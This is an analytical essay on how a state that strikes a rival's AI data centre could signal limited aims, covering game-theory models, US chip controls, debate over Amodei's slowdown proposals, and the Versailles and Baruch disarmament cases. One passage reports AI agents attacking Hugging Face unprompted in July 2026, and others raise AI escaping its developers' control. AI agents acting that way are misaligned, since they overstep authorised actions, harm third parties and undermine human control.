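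The attacker, A, could lose leverage by limiting its own AI. A cap would make A weaker than it would otherwise be, whereas keeping a deal with Vietnam is restraint in conduct. In the survey, respondents found a weaker China more trustworthy but less frightening, and on balance they were more willing to resist it.

A would give up less by restraining itself if its missiles and hackers did not depend on its newest models. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already credible, extra power may add little to its credibility while still making the promise of limited aims less believable. A would be in roughly that position after a successful strike on B's cluster. The survey did not test this case, since its respondents started out thinking China about as likely as not to carry out its threat.

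Members of the public imagining a dispute over islands are also in a very different position from a government that has just lost its main data centre. The researchers expect elites to reason similarly, though perhaps with effects of a different size. They also think, but did not test, that assurances are especially important when future disputes would resemble the present one, because giving way now shows that the target might give way again. This idea may matter more for AI, because developers build new models every few months and A would have frequent occasions to repeat its demand.

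### Restraint as a signal of motives

No state has yet waged a coercive campaign against a rival's AI projects, so A has no record of sparing them. It would have to show its intentions by what it gives up now. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how states can do this, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model.

When the model is applied to this case, A is one of two types, and only A knows which. A security-seeking attacker wanted only to remove the danger in B's project, and would rather see both sides restrained than take advantage of B. A dominance-seeking attacker has the opposite preference.

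Yoder and Haynes illustrate such preferences with example payoffs. Suppose B is security-seeking. If B holds back, it gets 2 when A also holds back and −1 when A competes. If B competes, it gets 1 when A holds back and 0 when A also competes. Let *t* be B's belief that A is security-seeking, and assume that only a security-seeking A will hold back. B then expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from holding back and *t* from competing, so holding back is better only if *t* is above one half.

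A can try to raise *t* by accepting a limit on its own AI. A loses something by accepting the limit but gains from B's trust, such as an end to the threat of retaliation. The limit separates the two kinds of attacker only if a security-seeking A would gain more than it loses and a dominance-seeking A would lose more than it gains.

The numbers in the table below are invented. B's trust is worth 5 to a security-seeking A and 7 to a dominance-seeking A, which also hopes to exploit B later.

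| Limit on A | Cost if security-seeking | Cost if dominance-seeking | Who accepts? | What B learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on a method A cannot yet use | 0 | 1 | Both | Nothing |
| Halt for 12 months | 2 | 8 | Only the security-seeker | A's aims are limited |
| Halt for 5 years while a third state advances | 9 | 20 | Neither | Nothing |

The 12-month halt works because it takes away something that only one kind of attacker wanted. Both would lose a year's progress and the income from it, but the dominance-seeker would also lose the chance to triple its lead. An equally expensive gesture, such as A compensating B for the ruined cluster, might fail because both kinds of attacker would lose the same sum. The security-seeker would find any payment below 5 worth making, and the dominance-seeker would gain even more by making it.

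B will not know the costs exactly, so it has to estimate how likely a dominance-seeker would be to accept. Call that probability *q*, and suppose a security-seeker always accepts. If B's belief beforehand was 0.3, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives its belief after A accepts:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *q*)

| Chance that a dominance-seeker accepts (*q*) | B's belief that A is security-seeking |
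| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

When *q* is 0.2, B's belief more than doubles and passes one-half, the threshold at which B should hold back too. B learns almost nothing from the same limit when *q* is 0.9. So B's opinion of A depends on what B thinks a worse government would have done in A's place.

The starting figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but a low one makes sense after an attack. Suppose B had thought the attacker equally likely to be a security-seeker or a dominance-seeker, and expected a security-seeker to strike with probability 0.3 and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.7. The strike alone would lower the probability B assigns to a security-seeker from 0.5 to 0.3. B might lower it further than this calculation justifies. Cebul and colleagues mention Max Abrahms's argument that people tend to assume a group that uses extreme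 means has extreme ends. Abrahms was writing about terrorists, but B might think the same way about an air raid.

B can treat a refusal as proof that A wants dominance only if a security-seeker would always accept. But a security-seeker may have honest reasons to refuse, such as a third state close behind. If a security-seeker would accept only 60% of the time, and *q* is still 0.2, acceptance raises B's belief that A is a security-seeker only to 0.56, while a refusal lowers it to 0.18 rather than zero.

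### Does the model work on people?

Kydd argued that however little two security-seeking states trust each other at first, they can find a starting concession large enough that a hostile state would not make it, but small enough that a friendly one would risk it. They can then build up to larger ones. Offensive realists doubt that such a middle range exists in practice. They object that a concession big enough to be convincing is too dangerous for a frightened state to make, and that hostile states will gladly make a small one and wait for a better moment.

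Yoder and Haynes ran an experiment to test the dispute with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round version of the game and produced 8,046 observations. They paired players at random and told them only the odds that their partner had friendly incentives: one in three, one in two or two in three. The second-round payoffs stayed fixed, with a top prize of $1, while the first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them.

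The results matched much of what Kydd predicted. Players with friendly incentives sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of friendly players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when first-round stakes had been intermediate.

But pairs cooperated much less than the model implied, and initial distrust affected cooperation even where the model implied it should not. At odds of one in three, close to B's 0.3, 60 to 80% of friendly pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

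Yoder and Haynes designed the game as an easy test, with clear rules and parameters that favoured cooperation. B would have more to lose than the laboratory players, would have no reliable odds to work from, and, unlike them, would recently have been attacked. A should therefore expect a one-year halt to change B's beliefs about A's aims by less than Bayes' rule allows.

If A made further concessions, B would learn more from a larger or different sacrifice than from a repeat of the first. A dominance-seeker that accepted one halt to win B's trust would probably accept a second, up to the point where betrayal was most advantageous. A second halt would therefore probably raise B's belief that A's aims are limited by less than an independent test would. If a dominance-seeker had only a 0.2 chance of passing each independent test, the second would raise that belief from 0.68 to 0.91.

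### Restraint that would convince nobody

These results rule out several forms of self-restraint that a government might want to offer. The simplest is a limit that requires A to give up nothing, such as a ban on fully automated AI research while A's laboratories are years from achieving it. The same ban becomes informative about A's aims once the laboratories are close. Similarly, a cap on training runs set just above A's next planned model is uninformative until A finishes that model.

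Limits that A can reverse at will are nearly as weak a sign of limited aims. Suppose A halts training but keeps its chips, staff and unfinished model ready. If A seeks dominance, it loses only the time it has spent waiting, because it can restart when B's attention moves elsewhere. B therefore learns very little from the halt on the first day, and slowly learns more as the months go by.

Secret restraint cannot persuade B, because B will revise its belief only on what it can observe. Even if A truthfully says it has stopped work, a government that had not stopped would say the same. The strength of the signal also depends on how well B could detect cheating. The easier it is to cheat unseen, the less a dominance-seeker gives up by accepting the limit, and the closer *q* gets to 1.

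How much B can learn from restraint also depends on who offers it. A state far behind the frontier has no prospect of dominating anyone through AI, so it would give up little by promising not to try. An attacker with an enormous lead also gives up little by halting new training if its existing models are already enough to dictate terms. B should learn most from restraint when the race is close and the months given up could have decided it.

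Even if A convinced B today that its aims were limited, it would have trouble assuring B about its next government. Suppose B's belief that A is security-seeking has reached 0.68, and B sees a 30% chance that a security-seeking government in A will give way to a dominance-seeking one within five years. If the reverse change is unlikely, B's belief that A will be security-seeking in five years is 0.68 × 0.7, or about 0.48, which is back below one half. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and worked to make Germany known for restraint. This helped delay an alliance between Russia and France for decades, but his successors eventually undid his work.

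### Believing A or limiting what it can do

B could also be reassured without learning what A wants, because its risk depends on how much damage A could do as well as how likely A is to exploit it. Suppose B would lose 100 if a dominance-seeking A exploited it. If B puts the probability that A's aims are limited at 0.3, it has a 70% chance of that loss, so its expected loss is 70. A convincing signal that raises the probability to 0.68 cuts the expected loss to 32. Now suppose that A instead accepts a limit that reduces the loss it could inflict to 20, and that every kind of attacker would accept this limit, perhaps because its allies insist on it. B learns nothing about A's motives, but its expected loss falls to 0.7 × 20, or 14.

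The two routes address different problems. A signal helps when B fears A because it does not know A's motives. In Fearon's commitment problem, B knows A's motives from the start and still prefers war, so proof of A's good intentions would change nothing. Cebul and colleagues allow one exception. If A will need other states to trust its promises in later disputes, it may keep its word to B to protect its reputation. This gives B some protection, but less as A's gain from betrayal grows, and a permanent lead in AI could mean A no longer needs a good reputation.

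The distinction affects which limits A should choose. A 12-month halt could reveal a lot about the present government, because a dominance-seeker would be very reluctant to lose the year. But once the halt ended, A would still have its 6-month lead and all its chips. Dismantling some of its clusters might reveal less about A's motives, if allies had forced it to, but would also restrain the government after next, since rebuilding a large cluster takes time.

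A has reason to fear this second kind of limit. It attacked because it distrusted B, and if it cuts its own capacity too far, B could overtake it. Even if A only wants security, it might refuse for that reason alone. It would find the step easier to accept if B's capacity fell or stopped growing at the same time, so that neither government had to rely on its opinion of the other.

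## Is it hypocritical to stop a rival's AI while building one's own?

If A disables B's cluster on the grounds that frontier AI is too dangerous, B will ask why the same work is safe in A's laboratories. This objection contains three claims. The moral claim is that a state has no right to condemn what it does itself. The evidential claim is that A reveals its real motive by exempting itself. The political claim is that the double standard will reduce support for A among its allies and its own public. Each claim needs different evidence, and A could answer one without answering the others.

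### American chip controls

US export controls on China are the best current example, though a mild one. Since October 2022, the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls destroy nothing China already has, but they are meant to slow its AI development, and the United States has accepted no equivalent limit at home.

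The controls seem to have held back Chinese hardware a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei was probably stuck with an older manufacturing process and could not pack more transistors into its chips, as its American competitors do. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close to the frontier, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. Both sources favour strict controls, and neither shows how many months the controls have delayed China's finished models.

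American officials have given two main reasons for the policy. One is military. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy in the Biden White House and now works for Anthropic, argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese technology companies cannot refuse to help their army or intelligence services. The other is to stay ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026).

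Policy has not always followed these reasons. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. Such sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that the chip is too dangerous for China to have, or with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead.

Chinese officials have long objected to the unequal treatment. In October 2025, after the United States criticised China's new export controls on rare earths, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry said the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and China's about 900.

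### Slower at home, but still ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down too. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

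He urged Washington to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. As Kumari notes, Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued in a second essay on 30 November that tighter controls would preserve the lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He still rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

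Whether this would count as reciprocal self-restraint depends on how much each state slows down. Suppose A starts 6 months ahead, controls hold B to half speed, and pacing holds A to three-quarters speed. After a year, A has made 9 months of progress and B has made 6, so A's lead has grown to 9 months even though A gave up 3 months of progress. The lead would stay at 6 months only if A also worked at half speed.

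Chinese officials focused on the American lead in AI. The commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Around the same time, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the charge of inconsistency most directly, saying that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while he seeks to slow China down and widen the American lead.

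These reactions are hard to interpret, partly because Amodei does not speak for the American government. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. China would also oppose chip controls even if the United States slowed its own laboratories, because the controls hurt Chinese companies, so its officials' anger doesn't show that an American slowdown would have satisfied them.

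Some critics outside China see the same tension. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in the New Indian Express, criticises Amodei for wanting the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It draws on a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one version of the race, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, this version ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. On that view, Amodei's plan needs more effort to persuade Beijing of the danger. The plan does include steps towards matching limits, though. The article counts four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

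### Does a hypocrite lose the right to object?

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) that anyone who blames another person commits themselves to examining their own conduct in the same way. A hypocrite skips this examination and so, in Wallace's view, treats his own interests as deserving more protection than other people's, although everyone has equal moral standing.

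G. A. Cohen, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), discussed who is in a position to condemn terrorists. He pointed out that an accused person can silence a critic without claiming innocence, by replying that the critic has done something similar or helped to bring the act about. B could say both to A, since A trains the same kind of model and B may have started its project only because A was ahead.

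But Cohen recognised that neither reply shows that the accused did nothing wrong. A doctor who smokes can be right that her patient should stop. If B's project is about to escape its developers' control, it threatens the same people whether or not A has behaved consistently. A can also defend itself without having the standing to blame B. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they call sabotage self-defence. They add that if a state began fully automated AI research, even its allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned, because they too would suffer if it lost control.

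To use this reply, A has to prove that the danger was real, with evidence that does not depend on its own word. Even then, self-defense could justify the strike, but it would not justify keeping the extra 12 months of lead that the strike produced. And if the danger comes from the method, A's allies and B could use the same argument against A's own automated research.

But the moral claim doesn't by itself require A to match B's limits. Wallace asks critics to examine themselves by the standard they apply to others. A could do that by putting its own laboratories through the tests that B's project failed. If they passed, A could keep training at full speed without being a hypocrite. The moral claim is even weaker against the chip controls, because a country can refuse to sell its products to a rival without condemning the rival for wanting them.

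### What the double standard reveals

A's decision to keep building can also be evidence of its motives. The strength of that evidence depends on the reason A gave for stopping B.

| A's stated reason | Does it apply to A's own work? | What B learns if A keeps building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's army would use the AI against A | No, though B can say the same about A's army | Little about A's honesty |
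| Developers could lose control of such capable AI | Yes, unless A's projects are safer | A may not believe its own warning, or may trust its own engineers more |
| A must stay ahead | No | Nothing new, because A has already said that it wants superiority |

The main American arguments for chip controls fall in the top and bottom rows, so the charge of hypocrisy fits them poorly. American leaders have openly said they want to stay ahead, and they are acting accordingly. The commerce ministry's word "hegemony" is more accurate. An honest bid for superiority isn't hypocritical, but it gives B no reason to believe A's aims are limited. The double standard is more revealing when A has cited the danger of losing control, since that danger exists wherever such systems are built.

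Even then, A might keep building for its own security because a third state is close behind. The double standard is therefore strong evidence of bad motives only if A had a realistic chance to stop.

A's best answer is that its own projects are safer. In his second essay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it and how societies govern it. If he is right, two models with the same capability can pose very different risks. One country's developers may test their systems thoroughly, hold back those that fail, and answer to courts, a free press and elected legislators, while another country's developers do none of this. Equal limits would then ignore this difference in risk, and A could fairly restrict B more than itself.

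For this answer to work, A must show that its systems are safer than B's at the same level of capability, and that they will stay safer as its companies race one another. B has good reasons to doubt both. A is judging its own case, and any government would be tempted to conclude that its own systems are safer. The record of American companies is also mixed. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

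On the other hand, the public knows about these failures partly because the companies reported them and let outsiders investigate. A country with no published incidents may just be hiding them. A's openness is therefore some evidence that its checks are better, as it claims, though B would still want to see them stop something.

A bigger difficulty is that B fears A's deliberate use of AI as well as accidents. An AI that reliably obeys A's government is less likely to escape but more useful against B, so better control strengthens A's claim to be safe while giving B more reason to worry. American developers already work with their government on offence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports in 2026 described half a dozen Anthropic engineers embedded with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations,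 presumably against China and Iran.

The appeal to better government has another weakness as an assurance. In a 2026 policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian regimes must not. There are serious reasons for that view, including the Chinese state's use of surveillance. But if A restricts B because of B's political system, B cannot earn equal treatment by making its laboratories safer. It would have to change that system, and its leaders may decide that this was A's aim all along.

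### What a double standard costs

In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (2009), the political scientist Martha Finnemore argued that moderate hypocrisy can help a dominant power reconcile its ideals with its interests, but unrestrained hypocrisy damages both the state and the values it appeals to. Using force takes a lot of resources, so even the strongest state benefits when others regard its power as legitimate. It gains this legitimacy partly by claiming to follow shared rules, so open double standards undermine its legitimacy.

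The United States depends on Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to help enforce its chip controls, because their companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. If those governments came to see the policy as a way for American companies to win, they would have less reason to enforce it. The controls have survived four years of Chinese complaints, so any damage from seeming hypocritical has evidently been bearable so far.

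*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people who condemn others imply that they behave well themselves, and that people dislike hypocrites because this implication is false. In one online study, 619 participants each read four scenarios (Association for Psychological Science, *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*) and judged people who condemned wrongdoing to be more moral. In other studies, participants found condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well, and judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own behaviour.

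The researchers also tested "honest" hypocrites, who condemn an act while admitting that they do it too. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. If states work the same way, A could soften the charge of hypocrisy by admitting that its own research is also dangerous. But later work by Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, as summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found that people who publicly said that lying is sometimes acceptable fared worse than hypocrites. Even if B forgave A for an honest double standard, B would still face A's longer lead.

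Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) studied how charges of hypocrisy affect foreign policy by testing "whataboutism", in which an accused country replies by pointing to its accuser's misdeeds. In 2021 they surveyed 2,452 American adults, who read two stories set in 2027. In one, a country had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a country had mistreated refugees. In both stories, the United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. Chow and Levin randomly varied whether the country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it replied. They compared each counter-charge with a reply of "no comment".

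| Accused country's reply | Change in approval of American behaviour | Change in support for sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States does the same today | −18 points | −10 points |
| The United States did the same decades ago | −13 points | −9 points |
| The United States has tortured suspected terrorists | −7 points | No clear change |

These are large effects for one or two sentences from a foreign spokesman. Approval fell about as much when an adversary made the charge (21 points for Russia) as when an ally did (22 points for Germany). Much of the effect seemed to come from lost credibility, as respondents became less sure that Washington cared about the principle it was defending. A's case would resemble the top row of the table, since A would be building frontier AI while attacking B for doing the same.

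A second survey, of 3,200 Americans in 2022, tested how the American government's response to a charge of hypocrisy affected approval. The government dismissed the charge, defended its conduct, or admitted fault and said that it had taken steps to improve. None of these responses helped in the election story. In the refugee story, putting American conduct in a wider context reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting fault reduced it by 11. The election story is closer to a dispute over AI because it concerns national security, which suggests that A could not easily limit the loss of approval through statements alone. Nobody has tested whether approval would recover if a government actually stopped doing what it had condemned.

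Chow and Levin measured support in the accuser's own country, so their results are evidence about whether Americans would back a campaign against B, but little evidence about whether B would believe A. The stories also favoured the accused, because respondents read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the counter-charge. Neither story involved a threat to the respondents' lives, and people who feared that B's AI could kill them might care much less about consistency.

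*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, in which American protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation found the same, and part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States specifically. Chip controls therefore probably harden Chinese opinion. But because the experiments tested only the American restrictions themselves, they can't separate anger at the restrictions from anger that the United States exempts itself.

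Governments may also react differently from survey respondents. Officials have intelligence reports, long experience of other states' double standards and more to lose from a mistake. They can also misjudge the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites overestimated how isolationist the public was. A president might therefore abandon a campaign against B because he or she wrongly expects a backlash. The survey evidence that double standards reduce public support is decent, but it is only a weak guide to what a government would do as a result.

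A can also point out that states accept unequal rules when they gain enough from them. Five countries have a veto on the United Nations Security Council, and nearly every other state has joined the organisation on those terms. Critics in India called the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states "nuclear apartheid", yet most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which created it. To use this argument, A has to show that B would consent to its lower rank, or at least that B gets something worthwhile in return. That is hard to show after a strike, because B did not agree to it and gained nothing from it.

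China has not offered that consent on AI. In September 2026, after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up AI talks, Guo said the talks would rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He did not say what reciprocity would require of either country's labs.

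## What happened when victors and monopolists promised to disarm too?

In 1919 the victors of the First World War threatened Germany with invasion and a continued blockade unless it signed the Treaty of Versailles, which cut its army to 100,000 men. They also suggested that Germany's disarmament would lead to everyone else's. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. In 1963 it accepted a limit on its own nuclear tests while looking for ways to stop China from getting the bomb.

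These three cases are among the closest historical parallels to an attacker that promises to restrain itself, but none is very close, because the stronger side never gave up its main advantage first. They are better evidence of how weaker states respond to promises and small limits than of how they would respond to a large limit.

### Versailles: a promise without a date

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's military. According to its opening, Germany accepted the limits to "render possible the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations" (Harvard Law School Library, *Versailles Treaty (28 June 1919)*).

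The Allies had made the same point on 16 June, in their answer to Germany's objections. A summary in The Spectator (1919), a British weekly, places the passage in the detailed reply sent with a covering letter by Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, though later writers often credit it to the letter itself. The magazine wrote that Germany "must begin to reduce her forces, as the Allies hope to do hereafter". The editors added an old French joke that if the death penalty is to be abolished, the murderers should stop killing first.

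Germany had to cut its army to 200,000 men within three months and to 100,000 by March 1920. The Allies set no figure, deadline or penalty for their own disarmament.

Inspection was just as one-sided. German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses* (1919) describes an Inter-Allied Military Control Commission that monitored Germany's compliance. No German inspected the Allies. Members of the League of Nations promised one another full and frank information about their armaments, but the defeated states were not members at first, according to 1914-1918-online's *Versailles, Treaty of*. Germany joined only in 1926.

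The Allies also gave two different reasons for disarming Germany. On 3 July 1919 the House of Commons heard that a Germany with a small army and no great arsenals could never wage a war of aggression, according to Hansard (1919), the record of its debates. On that view Germany was a special danger, and the Allies owed it nothing in return. The preamble to Part V implied that Germany would disarm first and other countries would follow. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had warned his allies in March that limiting Germany permanently would be pointless unless they accepted limits too.

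The victors did accept some limits at sea. In treaties of 1922 and 1930, the main naval powers agreed on ratios that controlled about nine-tenths of the world's naval armament, according to the State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. Each of those powers could build battleships, so each got limits on the others' fleets in return for limiting its own. On land, the victors had less to gain from Germany, which had already disarmed on paper. France, which Germany had invaded twice within half a century, wanted firm British and American guarantees before it cut its army, and never got any that it trusted.

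Meanwhile, Germany was cheating. Allied inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons, but when they left in January 1927 they reported that German officials had obstructed them for years. By then the German army was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union and preparing to train tank crews there.

The conference that was supposed to deliver general disarmament opened in Geneva in February 1932, more than twelve years after the promise. Germany demanded equality of rights, meaning that the others should disarm to its level or let it rearm towards theirs, and stopped attending later that year. Britain, France, Italy and the United States brought it back on 11 December by conceding equality "in a system which would provide security for all nations". Germany could read this as granting equality immediately, while France could read it as requiring security first.

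Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later. In October 1933 the British foreign secretary, John Simon, presented a revised plan under which the heavily armed states would start giving up weapons only after about four years of international supervision. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it would leave the League. When Hitler brought back conscription in March 1935, he blamed the other powers for failing to disarm.

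### Cause or pretext?

For Hitler, the unkept promise was mainly a pretext. In February 1933 he told his ministers that rearmament would come before everything else, even though the other powers had conceded equality to Germany two months earlier and the conference was still meeting. Germany's cheating in the 1920s began too early for Allied delay to explain it. The army was planning a much larger force in 1932, before Hitler took office.

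The victors' promise to disarm may still have affected how Hitler came to power. German politicians and the public thought the Treaty of Versailles too harsh, and the victors' failure to disarm gave nationalists an easy grievance. But Germany also had mass unemployment, and we can't know how much the grievance contributed.

The clearest damage was probably on the Allied side. Many people in Britain came to think that Germany's complaint had some merit, which made it harder to enforce the treaty when Hitler broke it openly. Chow and Levin's surveys on charges of hypocrisy are consistent with this.

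The promise gained the Allies very little in 1919, since the threat of invasion would probably have made Germany sign anyway. A dated promise would at least have let Germany's more moderate governments show voters what they had gained by complying, or given the Allies a deadline they would have been embarrassed to miss. A government in A's position might conclude that it should say nothing about its own AI unless it can give a date and a number.

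### Baruch put the bombs last

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up the atomic bomb. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its knowledge of how to make them, but only once an adequate system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place.

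Baruch explained the delay with an argument that any target of coercion could also use. He said that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it". He wanted the country to also have a guarantee against germ weapons, gas, and perhaps war itself. He set no date for the end of the process and did not say who would decide when control was adequate.

Earlier American plans also had the United States give up its bombs last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a three-stage plan in a November 1945 memorandum by Vannevar Bush, a senior science official. Countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages on the stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that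 December. The omission upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put the passages back.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early steps | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | All parties renounce atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
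| Later steps | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its know-how | A committee organises the exchange of atomic information |
| Who checks | The authority, through its own managers and inspectors | A second committee, under the Security Council |
| Who punishes | The signatories, with no veto to protect a violator | Each state, under its own laws; the veto stays |
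| Who is exposed first | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while American bomb production continues | The United States, which disarms before anyone has tested the controls |

The first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, focused on the plan's stages. Its writer asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Soviet officials also doubted that the inspectors would be neutral. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

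Some Americans, including Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, had similar objections. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power came from American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium resources. Baruch, he said, was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through without losing much.

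Baruch spent much more effort on the open veto in the Security Council. He wanted to remove it because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. His reasoning was an early version of what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a state needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage. But as Wallace pointed out, if one state broke the treaty, the veto would not stop the others from responding however they thought necessary, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant, so the two delegations spent months arguing about something less important than who would disarm first.

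In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a rejection. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the Soviet Union objected because the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

### Why neither side would go first

Two states can fail to make a deal that both want because neither trusts the other enough to go first. Suppose A and B would each gain 5 if both disarmed, but a state that disarmed first and got nothing in return would lose 12. If B has to go first and thinks A will follow with probability *p*, B's expected gain is 5*p* − 12(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 12/17, or about 0.71. The same threshold applies to A if A has to go first. If each thinks the other has a 0.6 chance of following through, neither will disarm first.

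Now suppose they disarm in 12 equal steps, taking turns. B is never more than one step ahead of A, so as long as the steps both have completed cancel out, B can lose only 1 if A quits. B will then go first if *p* is above one in six. The numbers are invented, but they show why negotiators like stages: each side needs less trust because it risks less at a time.

Exchanging concessions in stages only works if both sides can divide them into small pieces of similar value, and in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not. An early survey would reveal Soviet uranium deposits, and the Soviet Union could not take that information back if the deal collapsed. The United States could then build new bombs, since it would still know how.

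American disclosures would also have been risky, however. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and it did not want Stalin to know that. Stalin had decided to copy the American manufacturing process, so technical information would have helped him too. The American military was demobilising quickly and saw the bomb as a counter to the much larger Soviet army, so even a short halt in production looked dangerous to Washington.

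Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about inspection, because a list of their atomic sites could be used to choose targets. During the American monopoly, several generals and well-known writers argued for preventive war. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to give Moscow an ultimatum threatening atomic attacks on Soviet atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. His proposal combined coercion with a promise of self-restraint more directly than anything Truman's government offered. The United States would have promised to give up its own bombs eventually, but only after everyone else had submitted to control.

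B, whether China or the United States, would face the same problem if A demanded the locations of all B's training clusters before halting any of its own work. A could reduce the problem by halting first for a fixed period and asking for the list during the halt. If B refused, A could restart and would have lost only time, whereas B could never take back its list after handing it over. There is a good case for the side whose concession is easier to reverse going first, provided that a third state is not about to overtake it.

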